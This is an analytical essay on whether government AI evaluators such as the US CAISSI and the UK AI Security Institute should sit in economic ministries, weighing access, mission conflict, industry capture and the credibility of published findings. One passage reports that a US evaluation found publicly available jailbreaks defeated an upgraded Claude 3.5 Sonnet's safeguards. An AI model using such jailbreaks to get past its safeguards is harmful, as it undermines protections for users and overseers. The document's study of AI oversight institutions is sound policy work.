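# Arguments for and against housing AI evaluators in economic ministries

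## What an AI evaluator does and where a government can put it

An AI evaluator is a government office that tests advanced AI models for dangerous abilities and weak safeguards, usually without power to block a release. The United States and Britain each set one up in November 2023. *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) counts ten more countries, including France and Japan, that now have something similar. Both the American and British governments put their evaluator in an economic ministry, meaning a department whose main task is growth, trade, industry or the promotion of technology. The American one went to the Department of Commerce and the British one to the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT). This seems odd because an evaluator's job is to find faults in products that its ministry would like to see succeed. Defenders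 of the arrangement reply that companies would not have cooperated so readily with an evaluator housed elsewhere.

Both offices have changed their names. The American one opened as the AI Safety Institute. In June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick turned it into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a change he described as "Pro-Innovation, Pro-Science" in a statement on the US Department of Commerce's *AI Safety Institute* page. In September 2026 President Trump ordered federal agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" with "superintelligence" (Giella, 2026, *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*), and by October the office was the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). The British office was the AI Safety Institute until February 2025, when it became the AI Security Institute. Here, CAISSI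 and UK AISI refer to the American and British offices under all their names.

### From a model to a result

An evaluator first needs access to the model. Anyone can download the trained parameters of an open-weight model, so an evaluator can test one without permission. CAISI tested the Chinese open-weight model DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026, according to the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's measurement science agency, which houses CAISI. The leading American companies keep their best models on their own computers, so testing those models before the public can use them requires the company's agreement, known as pre-release access. The US institute signed its first such agreements, with OpenAI and Anthropic, in August 2024.

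Brookings' *A technical AI government agency plays a vital role* (2025) describes the US institute's evaluation, published in November 2024, of an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The testers measured the model's skill in biology, cyberattacks, and software and AI development, and compared it with its predecessor and two OpenAI models. They also tested its safeguards with publicly available "jailbreaks" (prompts that trick a model into answering what it should refuse). The model had improved in every area, and the jailbreaks worked. Such results may make a company proud of its model's abilities but embarrassed by its safeguards.

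Reporting is the last step, and it can come after a model's release. OpenAI put the full version of its o1 model on sale on 5 December 2024, and the institute's "pre-deployment" evaluation of it appeared on 18 December. There may also be no public report. The agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic did not provide for public transparency about the tests and did not cover every leading company, according to *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, a Congressional Research Service briefing for American lawmakers. Ministers also report findings. In September 2026 Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan (2026), in *Artificial intelligence update*, told Parliament of a UK AISI result from May, which showed that the length of cyber tasks that leading models could reliably complete had doubled every five months since late 2024.

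### Why evaluators rarely have powers

Neither the American nor the British evaluator can stop a sale or make a company hand over a model. The House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee noted in *Guardrails for growth* (2026) that UK AISI is not a regulator, and that voluntary cooperation does not guarantee access before release, disclosure of incidents, or any action when the public testers and the company disagree about a model's safety.

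Neither office can give orders to private firms, because ministers created both by announcement and no statute has given them that power. The voluntary approach is also a policy choice. President Trump's executive order of June 2026 invites developers to give the government up to 30 days with their most capable models, and it states that nothing in it authorises mandatory licensing or preclearance, as the law firm Taft notes in *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models*. In May, Trump had refused to sign an earlier draft, which allowed 90 days, because he feared it would weaken America's lead. The Next Web called the longer review mandatory, while IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, said it was also voluntary. The evaluators have not asked for more power either. In *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026), the AI Security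 Institute said it did not wish to mandate requirements for developers.

Evaluators can lose access that depends on a company's consent. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) reports that in September 2026 the White House asked the two companies to keep new models from the British testers until American agencies had reviewed them. The testers went without the models for 17 days. The law firm Ropes & Gray (2026) warned clients that the American review, though voluntary, could become one that companies are afraid to skip.

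An evaluator without regulatory powers can offer only information, so its work changes something only if a company, minister, customer or legislature believes it and acts on it. A regulator that can halt a sale, by contrast, has an effect whether or not anyone believes its reasons. An evaluator therefore depends heavily on its credibility, the degree to which outsiders have reason to change their beliefs when it publishes a finding.

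### What a parent department controls

An evaluator's parent department is the one that controls its budget, its appointments and, often, its publications. These powers are separate, so a government can limit the department's use of one without limiting the others.

The most obvious way for a parent body to control an evaluator is through its budget. In March 2025, Brookings described the US AI Safety Institute as a temporary body inside NIST and urged Congress to give it a permanent legal basis and adequate funds. Until a legislature gives an evaluator both, its superiors can shrink it without abolishing it.

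Appointments decide who runs the tests and whom those people answer to. In September 2026 the Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026) announced a new post for Leung, who had been both UK AISI's chief technology officer and the Prime Minister's adviser on AI, a role that included economic growth. In Washington, Lutnick invited two White House officials to help manage CAISSI, and the White House later planned to move three senior CAISSI officials under them, according to Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), which relied on a report by The Information.

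An evaluator's research agenda determines which dangers it looks for. The Future of Life Institute's *US AI Safety Institute (USAISI)*, a profile of the American office in its first form, lists risks to public safety, national security and individual rights among the office's subjects. The current mission statement, on NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* page, directs the evaluations to national security and to "demonstrable risks" such as cyberattack and biological and chemical weapons. In February 2025, a British minister similarly told Parliament that the British institute's work did not centre on freedom of speech or on deciding what counts as bias (Parallel Parliament, 2025). There may be good reasons for either a broader or a narrower agenda. But an evaluator cannot report a danger that nobody has asked it to look for, and outsiders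 will find that omission harder to notice than a suppressed report.

Control over publication matters most for an evaluator's credibility. A parent department that can approve a report can usually also delay it, cut parts of it or withhold it.

Insulation means rules that shield a body from political or industry pressure. Most such rules protect one thing each: fixed terms protect appointments, separate funding protects the budget, and a duty to publish protects the reports. An evaluator's independence therefore depends only partly on where it is housed. A ministry evaluator with all three protections could well be freer than a nominally independent one that has to plead for its grant every year.

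### The possible homes

Both founding governments put their evaluator in an economic ministry. The UK's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) is the clearer example because UK AISI was a directorate of the ministry, with no other body in between. In the paper that introduced the institute, DSIT described AI's potential to drive growth and productivity and said the government was determined to seize the opportunity.

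An independent agency is a public body outside any ministry, whose heads the government cannot freely dismiss or instruct. Britain's nuclear safety inspectorate, the Office for Nuclear Regulation, has been a separate public corporation since 2014. Neither the American nor the British AI evaluator has ever been an independent agency, though Britain has considered the idea. The Tony Blair Institute, a think tank, cited press reports that DSIT planned to use an AI bill to make UK AISI an arm's-length body. *Human rights committee calls for new AI safety law* (Woollacott, 2026) reports that Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights asked in September 2026 for a new oversight body with real powers over the whole AI supply chain.

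A science body exists to measure things and publish the measurements. It can also be part of an economic ministry, as NIST is part of the US Commerce Department. When Lutnick renamed the US institute CAISI in 2025, NIST (2025) told its advisers that the centre would stay within NIST. Anyone who praises or blames "the Commerce Department" for CAISI's record therefore needs to say whether they mean NIST, a laboratory used to measuring things, or the department above it, which has an interest in sales.

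A security agency is an intelligence, defence or cyber-defence body, which normally works in secret. The June 2026 order gave the National Security Agency (NSA), America's signals intelligence service, a classified process for measuring the cyber abilities of AI models. The NSA's director decides which models count as "covered frontier models" after consulting other offices, as Cooley's *AI Executive Order Creates Voluntary Framework for Frontier Models* (2026) explains. CAISSI keeps the unclassified tests, so the United States now has evaluators in two parts of government.

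The centre of government became a fifth possibility in 2026. On 22 July the British Prime Minister broke up DSIT and moved UK AISI to the Cabinet Office, the department that serves the Prime Minister and the cabinet, according to the UK government's *Machinery of Government changes*. The institute left an economic ministry but did not become independent, and it is still close to the government's work on economic growth. Responsibility for AI strategy and for the use of AI in the public sector moved with it, and a new AI Taskforce at the centre is meant to pursue AI's opportunities for growth.

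### Four claims for an economic ministry

Three years of history from two evaluators is not enough to show where in government an evaluator is best placed, particularly when both have been reorganised in that time. It helps to break the dispute into claims that can also be checked against evidence from older agencies, statistics and surveys. Supporters of an economic ministry make four such claims.

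Supporters say that housing evaluators in an economic ministry improves their access to industry, because companies will more readily show an unreleased model to the department that represents business than to one that might punish them. If so, evaluators in economic ministries should get models earlier, from more companies and on better terms than evaluators elsewhere, and should lose some of that access when they move out. UK AISI's transfer to the Cabinet Office is a small natural experiment. Equal access for a security agency or a private testing group would be evidence against the claim. The 17-day gap of September 2026 isn't evidence either way, because it resulted from another government's request.

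One argument for economic ministries is that they already employ technical staff who can measure things, or can attract them. NIST has tested facial recognition software since 2017, ranking the programs that developers choose to submit. UK AISI has over a hundred technical experts, according to Narayan (2026), *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI*. Cavanaugh and Camilleri credit it with drawing talent into government at salaries below the private sector's. Better evidence would show who joins, who stays, and whether they came because of the ministry. If people come to work with NIST's scientists, the attraction is NIST itself, which could in principle sit under another department.

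**Speed without new legislation** is the easiest advantage to check, because it only requires comparing dates. Commerce announced its institute on 1 November 2023, and by 19 November 2024 it had published a test of the abilities and safeguards of a model it had seen before release. That should be compared with the time a legislature needs to create an independent agency. Economic ministries may not be faster than other ministries, because a government can also open an office in a defence or interior department by announcement.

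The last argument for a growth ministry is **political protection**, the idea that it shelters an evaluator from politicians who suspect safety work of holding industry back. The American office did survive a change of president. An early draft of the press release announcing its renaming left its responsibilities largely unchanged, according to Axios' *AI Safety Institute to be renamed Center for AI Safety and Leadership* (2025). The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation attributed the office's survival to bipartisan support, in a statement by MacKenzie in *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*. If so, legislators and the public deserve as much credit as the ministry. Survival is also a weak test of protection. A stronger one is whether the office kept its budget, staff and subjects, and went on publishing results that domestic companies disliked.

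### Three claims against

An organisation has a **mission conflict** when it must both promote an industry and find fault with it. Under its mission statement, CAISI must evaluate dangerous capabilities and also guard against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology by foreign governments. This shows that the two missions coexist, but not that one distorts the other. Evidence of distortion would include reports that were delayed or softened when they would hurt domestic firms, or harsher treatment of foreign models than of American models with the same flaws. It would also be evidence if agencies found more faults after shedding their promotional duties. If their output stayed the same after the split, that would weaken the critics' case.

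**Capture** occurs when a public body bends its decisions toward the interests of the industry it examines. It can happen even where the parent body has no duty to promote industry, because companies can apply pressure through lobbying, job offers or threats to withdraw access. CAISI's mission statement makes it industry's "primary point of contact" in government, and NIST's consortium of outside organisations dropped "safety" from its name in 2026 and took up innovation and adoption, as The National (2026) reported. But contact with industry is not itself capture, and a name change that follows a president's policy may have nothing to do with lobbying. Stronger evidence would be a test dropped or a finding reworded because a company wanted it. To count against economic ministries in particular, capture would also have to be more common there than in independent agencies, which deal with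 the same companies and may need the same favours.

The claim about **doubted findings** could hold even if the other two failed. Even an honest evaluator might struggle to persuade outsiders, because those who cannot repeat its tests will consider who employs the testers. Surveys can show whether people trust an evaluator more in some institutions than in others, and an experiment could attribute the same finding to different bodies and compare how much readers' beliefs change. The actions of customers, insurers and foreign governments after a report appears are probably better evidence than their survey answers. The claim would weaken if the choice of institution made no difference to any of these groups, or if a record of publishing unwelcome results persuaded people wherever the evaluator was housed.

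## Theory of agencies with two missions and of capture by industry

Ministry officials whom the law tells to pursue both growth and safety may neglect safety even if they are honest and no lobbyist ever contacts them. The economic theory that explains why dates from the early 1990s. This problem differs from the more familiar one of capture, in which an industry gets an agency to serve its interests, and the two call for different remedies. Taking promotional work away from an agency, for example, may resolve the conflict between its missions without reducing capture.

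### Rewards steer attention

The theory starts with a principal, such as an employer or a legislature, who hands work to an agent and cannot watch everything the agent does. In older models, the agent had one task. *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) considers an agent with several tasks, where pay affects which tasks the agent works on as well as how hard the agent works. One of its examples is the proposal to pay teachers according to their pupils' test scores. Critics expected teachers to drill the basic skills that tests measure and to neglect curiosity and creative thinking.

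In the model, an agent spends t₁ hours on a task that the principal can measure and t₂ hours on one that the principal cannot. The burden of this work on the agent is C(t₁ + t₂), which depends only on the total hours. The principal pays a₁ for each unit of the first task and can pay nothing for the second. If a₁ is above zero, the agent always earns more from an hour on the first task, so t₂ falls to zero. If the second task is essential, the principal does best to drop the bonus and pay a flat salary. Holmstrom and Milgrom prove this for a builder whose client can measure punctuality but not care. The proof assumes that people will do some work without a bonus, which seems right for most government scientists.

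In a more general version, work on one task can make the other harder or easier. The best reward for the measured task then depends on this quantity:

B₁ − B₂ × (C₁₂ / C₂₂)

B₁ and B₂ are the values to the principal of a little more work on the measured task and the unmeasured task, respectively. C₁₂ is how much more burdensome a further hour on one task becomes as the agent works more on the other. C₂₂ is how much more burdensome a further hour on the unmeasured task becomes as the agent works more on that same task. When C₁₂ is positive, the tasks are substitutes, and the principal should reward the measured task less, perhaps not at all. When C₁₂ is negative, they are complements, and a stronger reward for the measured task helps both.

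Much of the dispute over economic ministries is about the sign of C₁₂, which determines whether safety and growth are complements. Defenders tend to assume that they are, because customers buy products they trust. This is surely correct for part of an evaluator's work. Helping a company repair a weak safeguard before launch is good for both safety and sales, and testing a foreign rival's model does the home industry no harm. But a report that the country's leading model can help people make a pathogen could hurt sales even though it serves safety. The theory therefore implies that an evaluator in a growth ministry will be busy with work that suits both missions but slow with work that brings them into conflict.

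### From employees to agencies

Legislatures can hold unpleasant hearings, cut budgets, and widen or narrow an agency's responsibilities, and presidents can remove appointees. Biber (2009), in *Too Many Things to Do*, treats these powers as incentives for agencies, though he concedes that they are much cruder than wages. He concludes that an agency will neglect a goal that both conflicts with its main goal and is hard for outsiders to measure. This does not require capture or laziness. Even an agency that shares all the legislature's aims can neglect such a goal, because the legislature cannot be sure that the agency shares them and so rewards what it can see.

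Biber's main case is the US Forest Service. A 1960 law required the Service to manage its land for recreation, grazing, water and wildlife as well as timber. Timber is easy to count, while rare animals are hard to count because they are few and they hide. There was evidence that as timber became more valuable, the Service was opening areas it had earlier closed to loggers, and in 1964 Congress took over the power to create or abolish wilderness areas. Biber finds no bad faith in this. The foresters' training and their sense of what their colleagues valued kept them from developing good measures of anything besides timber.

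A growth ministry that houses an AI evaluator is in a similar position, because it can count investment, jobs and data centres but not the disasters that testing prevented.

Biber also considers the possibility that the Service was doing what Congress wanted, since Congress kept asking for higher timber sales when it set the budget. A government that puts its evaluator in a growth ministry may likewise want growth to come first. In that case, any neglect of safety is the government's policy, and moving the evaluator to another ministry will not change it.

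Officials also care about their reputations. *The economics of career concerns, part II* (Dewatripont, Jewitt and Tirole, 1999) models officials who work hard because outsiders will judge their talent by their results. Having several missions weakens this motive. "Fuzzy" missions, where outsiders do not know which goals an agency is pursuing, weaken it further, because outsiders can infer little from poor results if officials may have been working on something else. The American evaluator seems to have this problem, since it must both test for dangers and resist burdensome foreign regulation. An outsider who sees few critical reports cannot tell whether the testers found little or spent the year opposing foreign rules. In the same model, agencies with several missions get less autonomy, and officials who specialise have stronger incentives.

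Holmstrom and Milgrom also recommend specialisation. In their model, an employer divides many small tasks between two identical workers. The employer does best to give one worker all the tasks that are hard to measure, with weak bonuses, and the other all the tasks that are easy to measure, with strong bonuses. The employer can then reward the measurable work without drawing anyone away from the rest. Some evidence suggests that organisations respond to measurement in roughly the way the wider theory implies. Among American electronics firms, the difficulty of measuring an individual's sales was the best predictor of whether a firm employed its own sales staff or used independent agents. But those firms had profits at stake, and ministries may be slower to learn.

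Holmstrom and Milgrom add that some tasks cannot be separated, such as producing a lot and producing it well. This also applies within a separate safety office. If its budget depends on the number of models it tests, its staff have a reason to run many shallow tests and few deep ones.

### One hundred staff-days

In a hypothetical example, an agency has 100 staff-days to divide between growth and safety. A day on growth is worth 3 units to the country, and the agency gets credit for all 3. A day on safety is worth 5, but the agency gets credit for only 2 because its superiors cannot see the rest. An agency that wants credit will therefore spend every day on growth, and the country will get 300 units instead of the 500 it would have got from safety.

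A separate safety unit with the same 100 days and no growth work would produce 500 if companies showed it everything they would have shown the ministry. If they showed it less, its work would lose value, and a 40% loss would bring it down to the ministry's 300. The separate unit is therefore better as long as the loss is smaller than that.

| Arrangement | Days on growth | Days on safety | Value |
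|---|---|---|---|
| Ministry that chooses freely | 100 | 0 | 300 |
| Ministry with 50 days reserved for safety | 50 | 50 | 400 |
| Separate unit with full access | 0 | 100 | 500 |
| Separate unit that loses 40% through lost access | 0 | 100 | 300 |

The second row shows an alternative to reorganisation, which is a law that reserves half of the ministry's days for safety. Under such a law, the separate unit has to produce more than 400 points to be the better option, so it must lose less than 20%. Better measurement would also work. Once superiors can see more than 3 of the 5 points that a safety day is worth, the agency will choose safety without being told to.

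The 40% threshold comes from the ratio of 3 to 5, so people who disagree about the dangers of AI will disagree about the threshold. If a safety day is worth 10, the separate unit is still the better choice after losing two thirds of its value, but if it is worth 3.5, a loss of 15% is too much. The loss also depends on which companies refuse access, not just how many. An evaluator with access to nine companies out of ten may have lost most of its value if the tenth has the most capable model.

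The example assumes that each extra day spent on a task is worth as much as the last, which is why all the days go to one task. In reality, the first safety test is probably worth more than the hundredth. A ministry would then do some safety work without being required to, and a safety unit with a single mission would eventually do too much of it.

### How an industry captures an agency

Bagley (2010) warned in *Protecting the Public Interest*, testimony to a US Senate subcommittee, that capture is hard to recognise because in practice it can look a lot like cooperation. This is a particular problem with AI evaluators, who work entirely through cooperation.

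The economist George Stigler gave the theory of capture its best-known form in 1971. He argued that an industry can benefit greatly from regulation and has votes and money to offer politicians, so it tends to acquire the regulation and have it run for its own benefit. *The Politics of Government Decision-Making* (Laffont and Tirole, 1991) models an agency that stands between a legislature and a firm. The agency may learn something about the firm that the legislature does not know, and it can report this or keep quiet. The firm gains if the agency keeps quiet, so it has a reason to reward the agency for doing so. Laffont and Tirole therefore reject the view that regulation simply goes to whichever group will pay most. In their model, an industry has most power when it profits from the legislature's lack of information.

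That gap in knowledge is wide for closed AI models, since the company holds the model, its training records and its own test results. Laffont and Tirole's remedy is to reduce what the industry gains from officials' silence, which a government does in their model by leaving the firm with less profit to protect. The nearest equivalent for an AI evaluator might be a duty to publish every result on a fixed date, so that officials could not withhold results in return for favours. But that duty would also give companies a reason to avoid the evaluator.

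*Insulating Agencies* (Barkow, 2010) describes how industries put pressure on American regulators. Industries have more money than public interest groups and are better organised, so they can watch an agency closely and challenge its decisions in court. Lawsuits are less of a threat to an AI evaluator, which makes no rules and so gives companies little to sue over. Industries also lobby the legislators who control an agency's budget. Arthur Levitt, who chaired the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the American stock market regulator, from 1993 to 2001, recalled that its overseers in Congress constantly threatened to cut its funds if it pursued aggressive rules. An evaluator without a permanent legal basis is at least as exposed to threats of this kind.

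Regulators also need to know how an industry works and what it can do, and often only the industry can tell them. An AI evaluator may need a company's engineers to explain how a model's safeguards fit together, and it is hard to judge their explanation without knowing as much as they do.

The prospect of a later job is a subtler influence, because an official who expects to join the industry does not want to make enemies there. Barkow's example is again the SEC, which did not act against two widespread and well-known trading abuses until New York's attorney general had brought a case. Specialists on the agency blamed a culture in which people who might soon move to private practice preferred not to cause trouble. For AI testers, job prospects could either encourage or discourage rigor. AI companies hire people who are good at breaking models, so a junior tester may improve her prospects by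 finding a spectacular flaw. The temptation to hold back is probably stronger for the senior officials who decide what to do about the finding.

Shared staff is the route to capture that most clearly belongs to economic ministries. Any evaluator will recruit from the companies it tests, because few other people have the skills. In a growth ministry, though, the official who negotiates a data centre with a company may also have to approve a report on its model. That official has a reason to keep the company happy even if it offers her nothing.

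### Access as a favour

A regulator with legal powers relies on industry for explanations, but an evaluator without such powers relies on industry for access to the model, unless the model is open-weight.

A company will keep granting pre-release access as long as it expects to gain more than it loses. It gains expert testing, early warning of flaws and the government's goodwill, but an embarrassing report can hurt it. The more candid the evaluator is, the greater that harm, so an evaluator that wants access to the company's next model has a reason to soften its findings on the current one. This pressure exists even if everyone involved is honest and no company ever makes a threat. An independent agency that relies on companies' consent faces it just as a ministry does.

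The closest precedent in Barkow's article is American bank supervision. Two federal supervisors, the Office of Thrift Supervision and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, were funded by fees from the institutions they oversaw, which could switch supervisor with little effect on their business. Barkow argues that these fees, which are supposed to protect an agency from politicians, led the two offices to compete for institutions by using their powers to override state consumer protection laws. Not all scholars accept that the offices competed. If they did, AI companies are in a stronger position than the banks were, because they can decline to be tested at all, whereas a bank had to have some supervisor.

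A growth ministry might improve evaluators' access to AI companies in two ways. It can offer companies more goodwill, especially if it also handles export licences or large investments. It can also make reports less damaging to them, because it controls publication. Only the first clearly improves safety. If companies cooperate because they expect discretion, the ministry gains part of the access its supporters admire by being less candid about what evaluators find.

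The staff-days example can take this into account. Suppose a law reserves all 100 days in the ministry for safety, so that mission conflict no longer affects how staff spend their time. The ministry's unit sees every model, but delay and softened wording reduce the value of its work by a third, to 333. A separate unit publishes everything it finds, but companies withhold enough to reduce the value of its work by a quarter, to 375. The separate unit does better here, but swapping the two fractions would reverse the result. Comparing the two arrangements therefore requires both fractions, and the one for softened findings is much harder to obtain. It is also easy to overestimate, because an unpublished finding still has value if the company quietly fixes the flaw, though it doesn't help outsiders decide whether to believe the evaluator.

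### Insulation

The law protects the heads of American independent agencies from dismissal and usually gives each agency several members with staggered terms. Barkow thinks these protections are useful but too weak where a rich industry faces a scattered public. Presidents have generally secured a majority for their own party on such commissions within two years of taking office. Barkow therefore looks to less familiar protections, above all those involving money and jobs.

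A legislature can let an agency send its budget request straight to lawmakers without the president's approval, but this alone may achieve little. The Consumer Product Safety Commission can send its request to Congress at the same time as to the White House, yet it went decades without a budget increase. Compulsory industry fees protect an agency better, if the firms cannot leave. This largely rules out fees for a voluntary evaluator, because companies could avoid paying by refusing the test.

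Limits on later employment deal with the revolving door directly, but AI testers who could not go back to industry would give up a great deal of pay. A cooling-off period for only the few officials who approve reports would cost less, and it would bring most of the benefit if the temptation lies mainly with them.

Barkow also values having members from both parties, because a member who dissents in public alerts the legislature that something may be wrong. An evaluator with a single director has no other members to do this, but giving its chief scientist the right to publish disagreements might serve the same purpose.

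Few of these protections require an evaluator to leave its ministry, but most require a statute, which is hard to get. Bagley's *Agency Hygiene* (2010), a reply to Barkow, objects that her rules leave open what to do about an agency that an industry has already captured. Congress could redesign such an agency, but experience suggests a very long wait, and Congress would need both good information about the capture and the political will to act on it. This is a reason to write the protections early, before anyone has much to lose from them. The American and British governments created their evaluators by announcement, so the evaluators began without these protections.

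### What happens after a split

Giving each mission its own agency does not end the conflict between the missions. Biber points out that it would be silly to have separate agencies for logging, mining and grazing on the same land, because they would need constant coordination, and whoever coordinated them would face the same conflicting goals. With AI, somebody still has to decide whether a dangerous test result justifies delaying a profitable launch. After a split, two agencies argue about this in front of the cabinet instead of two officials arguing inside a ministry. Outsiders can see the argument more easily, but the smaller agency may lose it.

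In that argument, an evaluator without powers would be what Biber, borrowing from the legal scholars DeShazo and Freeman, calls an agency as lobbyist. It can comment on another body's decision, but that body can ignore it. Agencies are also reluctant to criticise one another openly. The Environmental Protection Agency, for example, was wary of making harsh comments on other agencies' plans. In 1972 an observer of American water projects noted that agencies which reviewed each other's schemes had found ways to blur their main disagreements within a few years.

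An agency that lobbies another sometimes succeeds, however. The federal commission that licenses hydroelectric dams had long put quick approval ahead of the environment. In 1986 Congress required it to take the comments of fish and wildlife agencies more seriously. DeShazo and Freeman found that it then attached more environmental conditions to its licences, and that this increase was associated with greater participation by those agencies. The law changed at the same time, so comments alone might not have had this effect. The case suggests that an evaluator outside the ministry needs the decision-maker to have a legal duty to respond to it.

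A second reply to the critics is that industry can capture agencies with a single mission too. The SEC had no growth ministry above it when it allowed the trading abuses to continue. Barkow cites writers, starting with Marver Bernstein in 1955, who thought independent commissions were more open to private pressure than other parts of government. She doubts this because industry also lobbies the White House, presidents need money and support to win elections, and the White House office that reviews regulations works less openly than the agencies do. An agency more removed from these pressures should be relatively safer, though still far from safe. Her argument is plausible, but it concerns presidents and commissions. It does not show that a commerce ministry is easier to capture than an independent evaluator that needs the same companies' consent. Famous failures don't settle the question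 either. A Cato Institute review of Christopher Carrigan's book *Structured to Fail?* lists three agencies with conflicting duties that failed, but such a list leaves out the ones that did not.

The defenders' best reply is that a growth ministry may have the standing to make the cabinet listen when a test finds something serious, whereas the cabinet can ignore a warning published by a small independent office. Biber's account of the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House budget office, shows how much influence such standing can bring. President Reagan had OMB review other agencies' draft regulations. In August 1983 its officials could not name one rule that an agency had issued against their objections, and three years later they could name only six. OMB got its way because it controlled the agencies' budgets and had the president's backing, not because it was independent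 or had better science.

A commerce or technology minister has limited power, but more than the head of a testing laboratory. When the minister responsible for growth says that a launch should wait, colleagues cannot easily dismiss the warning as the usual complaint from safety officials. But the conflict between promoting growth and ensuring safety makes the minister less likely to give that warning. The ministry's standing probably helps most in a clear emergency, when its growth and safety officials agree about the danger. When a result is ambiguous, and one official finds it alarming while another sees a reason for further study, the warning may never reach the cabinet.

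## Theory of when the public should believe an evaluator's findings

When a ministry responsible for economic growth announces that the country's best-selling AI model is safe, readers know it would have liked to say so whatever the tests showed. The report may well be true, but it is weaker evidence than the same report from a publisher with nothing to gain. How much weaker depends on whether the publisher can lie or can only withhold findings, and on whether the findings are good or bad news.

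### Advice from an interested party

In *Strategic Information Transmission*, Crawford and Sobel (1982) study a sender who knows something that a receiver needs to know before making a decision that affects them both. The sender can say anything, and the receiver knows what the sender wants. Crawford and Sobel show that the sender in effect reveals only which of several ranges the truth lies in, and that the reports are more informative when the two sides' interests are closer.

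For example, a ministry's testers might score a model's danger from 0 to 100, with every score equally likely. The public wants to take precautions that match the score, while the ministry would prefer precautions 10 points lower. If the public believed the ministry's reported scores, the ministry would subtract 10 from each. The public would learn to add 10 back, the ministry would then subtract 20, and the reported scores would soon become meaningless.

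The public can still believe two broad categories, though. Suppose the ministry calls scores below 70 "low" and the rest "high", and the public responds with precautions at the middle of each range, 35 for "low" and 85 for "high". At a score of 70 the ministry wants precautions of 60, which is 25 points from either level, so it does not care which word it uses. It prefers "low" at any lower score and "high" at any higher score, so it has no reason to lie. By the same calculation, each category must be 40 points wider than the one above it, which leaves no room for a third. If the two sides were only 2 points apart, there could be five categories. If they were 25 or more apart, the public should ignore the ministry altogether.

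In this example, "high" narrows the danger to a 30-point range, while "low" narrows it only to a 70-point range, so the ministry's warnings are more informative than its reassurances.

### A thousand models

The difference between warnings and reassurances is larger when a ministry falsifies some of its results. Suppose that one model in five is dangerous, and that a test flags 90% of dangerous models and 10% of safe ones. Of 1,000 models, the test flags 180 of the 200 dangerous ones and 80 of the 800 safe ones. An office that publishes honestly therefore issues 740 clean reports, of which 20 (2.7%) are about dangerous models, and 260 adverse reports, of which 180 (69%) are about dangerous models.

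Now suppose the parent department turns a random half of the adverse findings into clean reports. This adds 130 clean reports, 90 of them about dangerous models, so 110 of the 870 clean reports (12.6%) are now about dangerous models. Of the 130 remaining adverse reports, 90 are about dangerous models, which is still 69%.

A growth ministry's reassurances thus lose value. Its warnings remain credible because the ministry falsifies results only by replacing warnings with reassurances, so every warning it publishes is a genuine test result. However, it publishes half as many warnings as it would if it reported honestly, which is a serious loss to anyone who needed one of those it withheld.

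Even if the department rewrites only one adverse finding in ten, the chance that a model with a clean report is dangerous nearly doubles, to 5.0%. If it rewrites all of them, the chance is 20%, the same as for models in general, so nobody learns anything from the reports.

Suspicion alone causes some of this damage. If a ministry is honest but readers see an even chance that it rewrites half of its adverse findings, they should put the chance that a system with a clean report is dangerous at about 8%, three times the true figure.

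A ministry can gain from misleading readers even when they allow for its bias. For example, a hospital might use a model only if the chance of danger is below 10%. Without any reports it would use none, since one model in five is dangerous. With honest reports it would accept all 740 models that the test clears. If the ministry rewrote half of its adverse findings as clean, the hospital would stop trusting clean reports and buy nothing. But if the ministry rewrote only about a third, the hospital would still buy every model with a clean report, including those whose findings were rewritten.

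Gentzkow, Shapiro and Stone (2014) reach a similar result for news in *Media Bias in the Marketplace*. In their model, an owner who cares enough about what readers do will slant the reports, and the slant changes what even fully rational readers do. The owner never slants them completely, because people would then stop reading.

### The opposite bias

Some bodies get the blame for disasters but no credit for sales. Suppose an evaluator in such a body reports half of its 740 clean results as alarms. Of the remaining 370 clean reports, 10 are about dangerous models, which is 2.7%, the same share as before. But the body now issues 630 alarms, of which only 190 are about dangerous models. A model that receives an alarm therefore has only a 30% chance of being dangerous, compared with 20% for an untested model.

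| What the publisher does with 1,000 results | Clean reports | Share dangerous | Adverse reports | Share dangerous |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Publishes honestly | 740 | 2.7% | 260 | 69% |
| Turns half of adverse findings into clean reports | 870 | 12.6% | 130 | 69% |
| Turns half of clean results into alarms | 370 | 2.7% | 630 | 30% |

Moving an evaluator out of an economic ministry therefore does not guarantee its credibility. If it moved to a body with the opposite bias, its reassurances would be believable but its warnings would be doubtful. That might suit a hospital choosing a product, but probably not a government deciding when to prepare for an emergency.

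A growth ministry can have both biases at once, since it would like domestic models to pass but may be happy to see a foreign rival's model fail. In that case, readers should discount its reassurances about domestic models and its warnings about foreign ones, but they can mostly trust its criticism of domestic models and its praise of foreign ones.

### Why a biased adviser can be worth having

Calvert (1985), *The value of biased information*, offers some support to those who favour housing evaluators in economic ministries. It shows that a rational decision maker can have good reason to seek biased advice, even when it is no easier to get than neutral advice. Myers (1998), *When biased advice is a good thing*, applies the idea to foreign policy and argues that an unexpected recommendation from a biased adviser alerts a leader to harm in a way that a neutral adviser cannot. Similarly, a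 minister keen on a launch may dismiss a safety campaigner's objection, but should worry if the growth ministry's own testers object.

Gentzkow and colleagues explain that advice is useful only if it can change what the listener does. A minister who would stop a launch only in an extreme case wants an adviser who says "stop" only in extreme cases. A more cautious adviser would say it too often, and the minister could not tell which objections were grave. By the same reasoning, a cautious hospital is better off with a cautious adviser.

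This argument defends an evaluator that sets a high bar for an adverse verdict and applies it honestly, but not one that rewrites results. Gentzkow and colleagues call the first practice filtering and the second distortion. In their framework, a distorted report can never be more useful to a reader than a truthful one.

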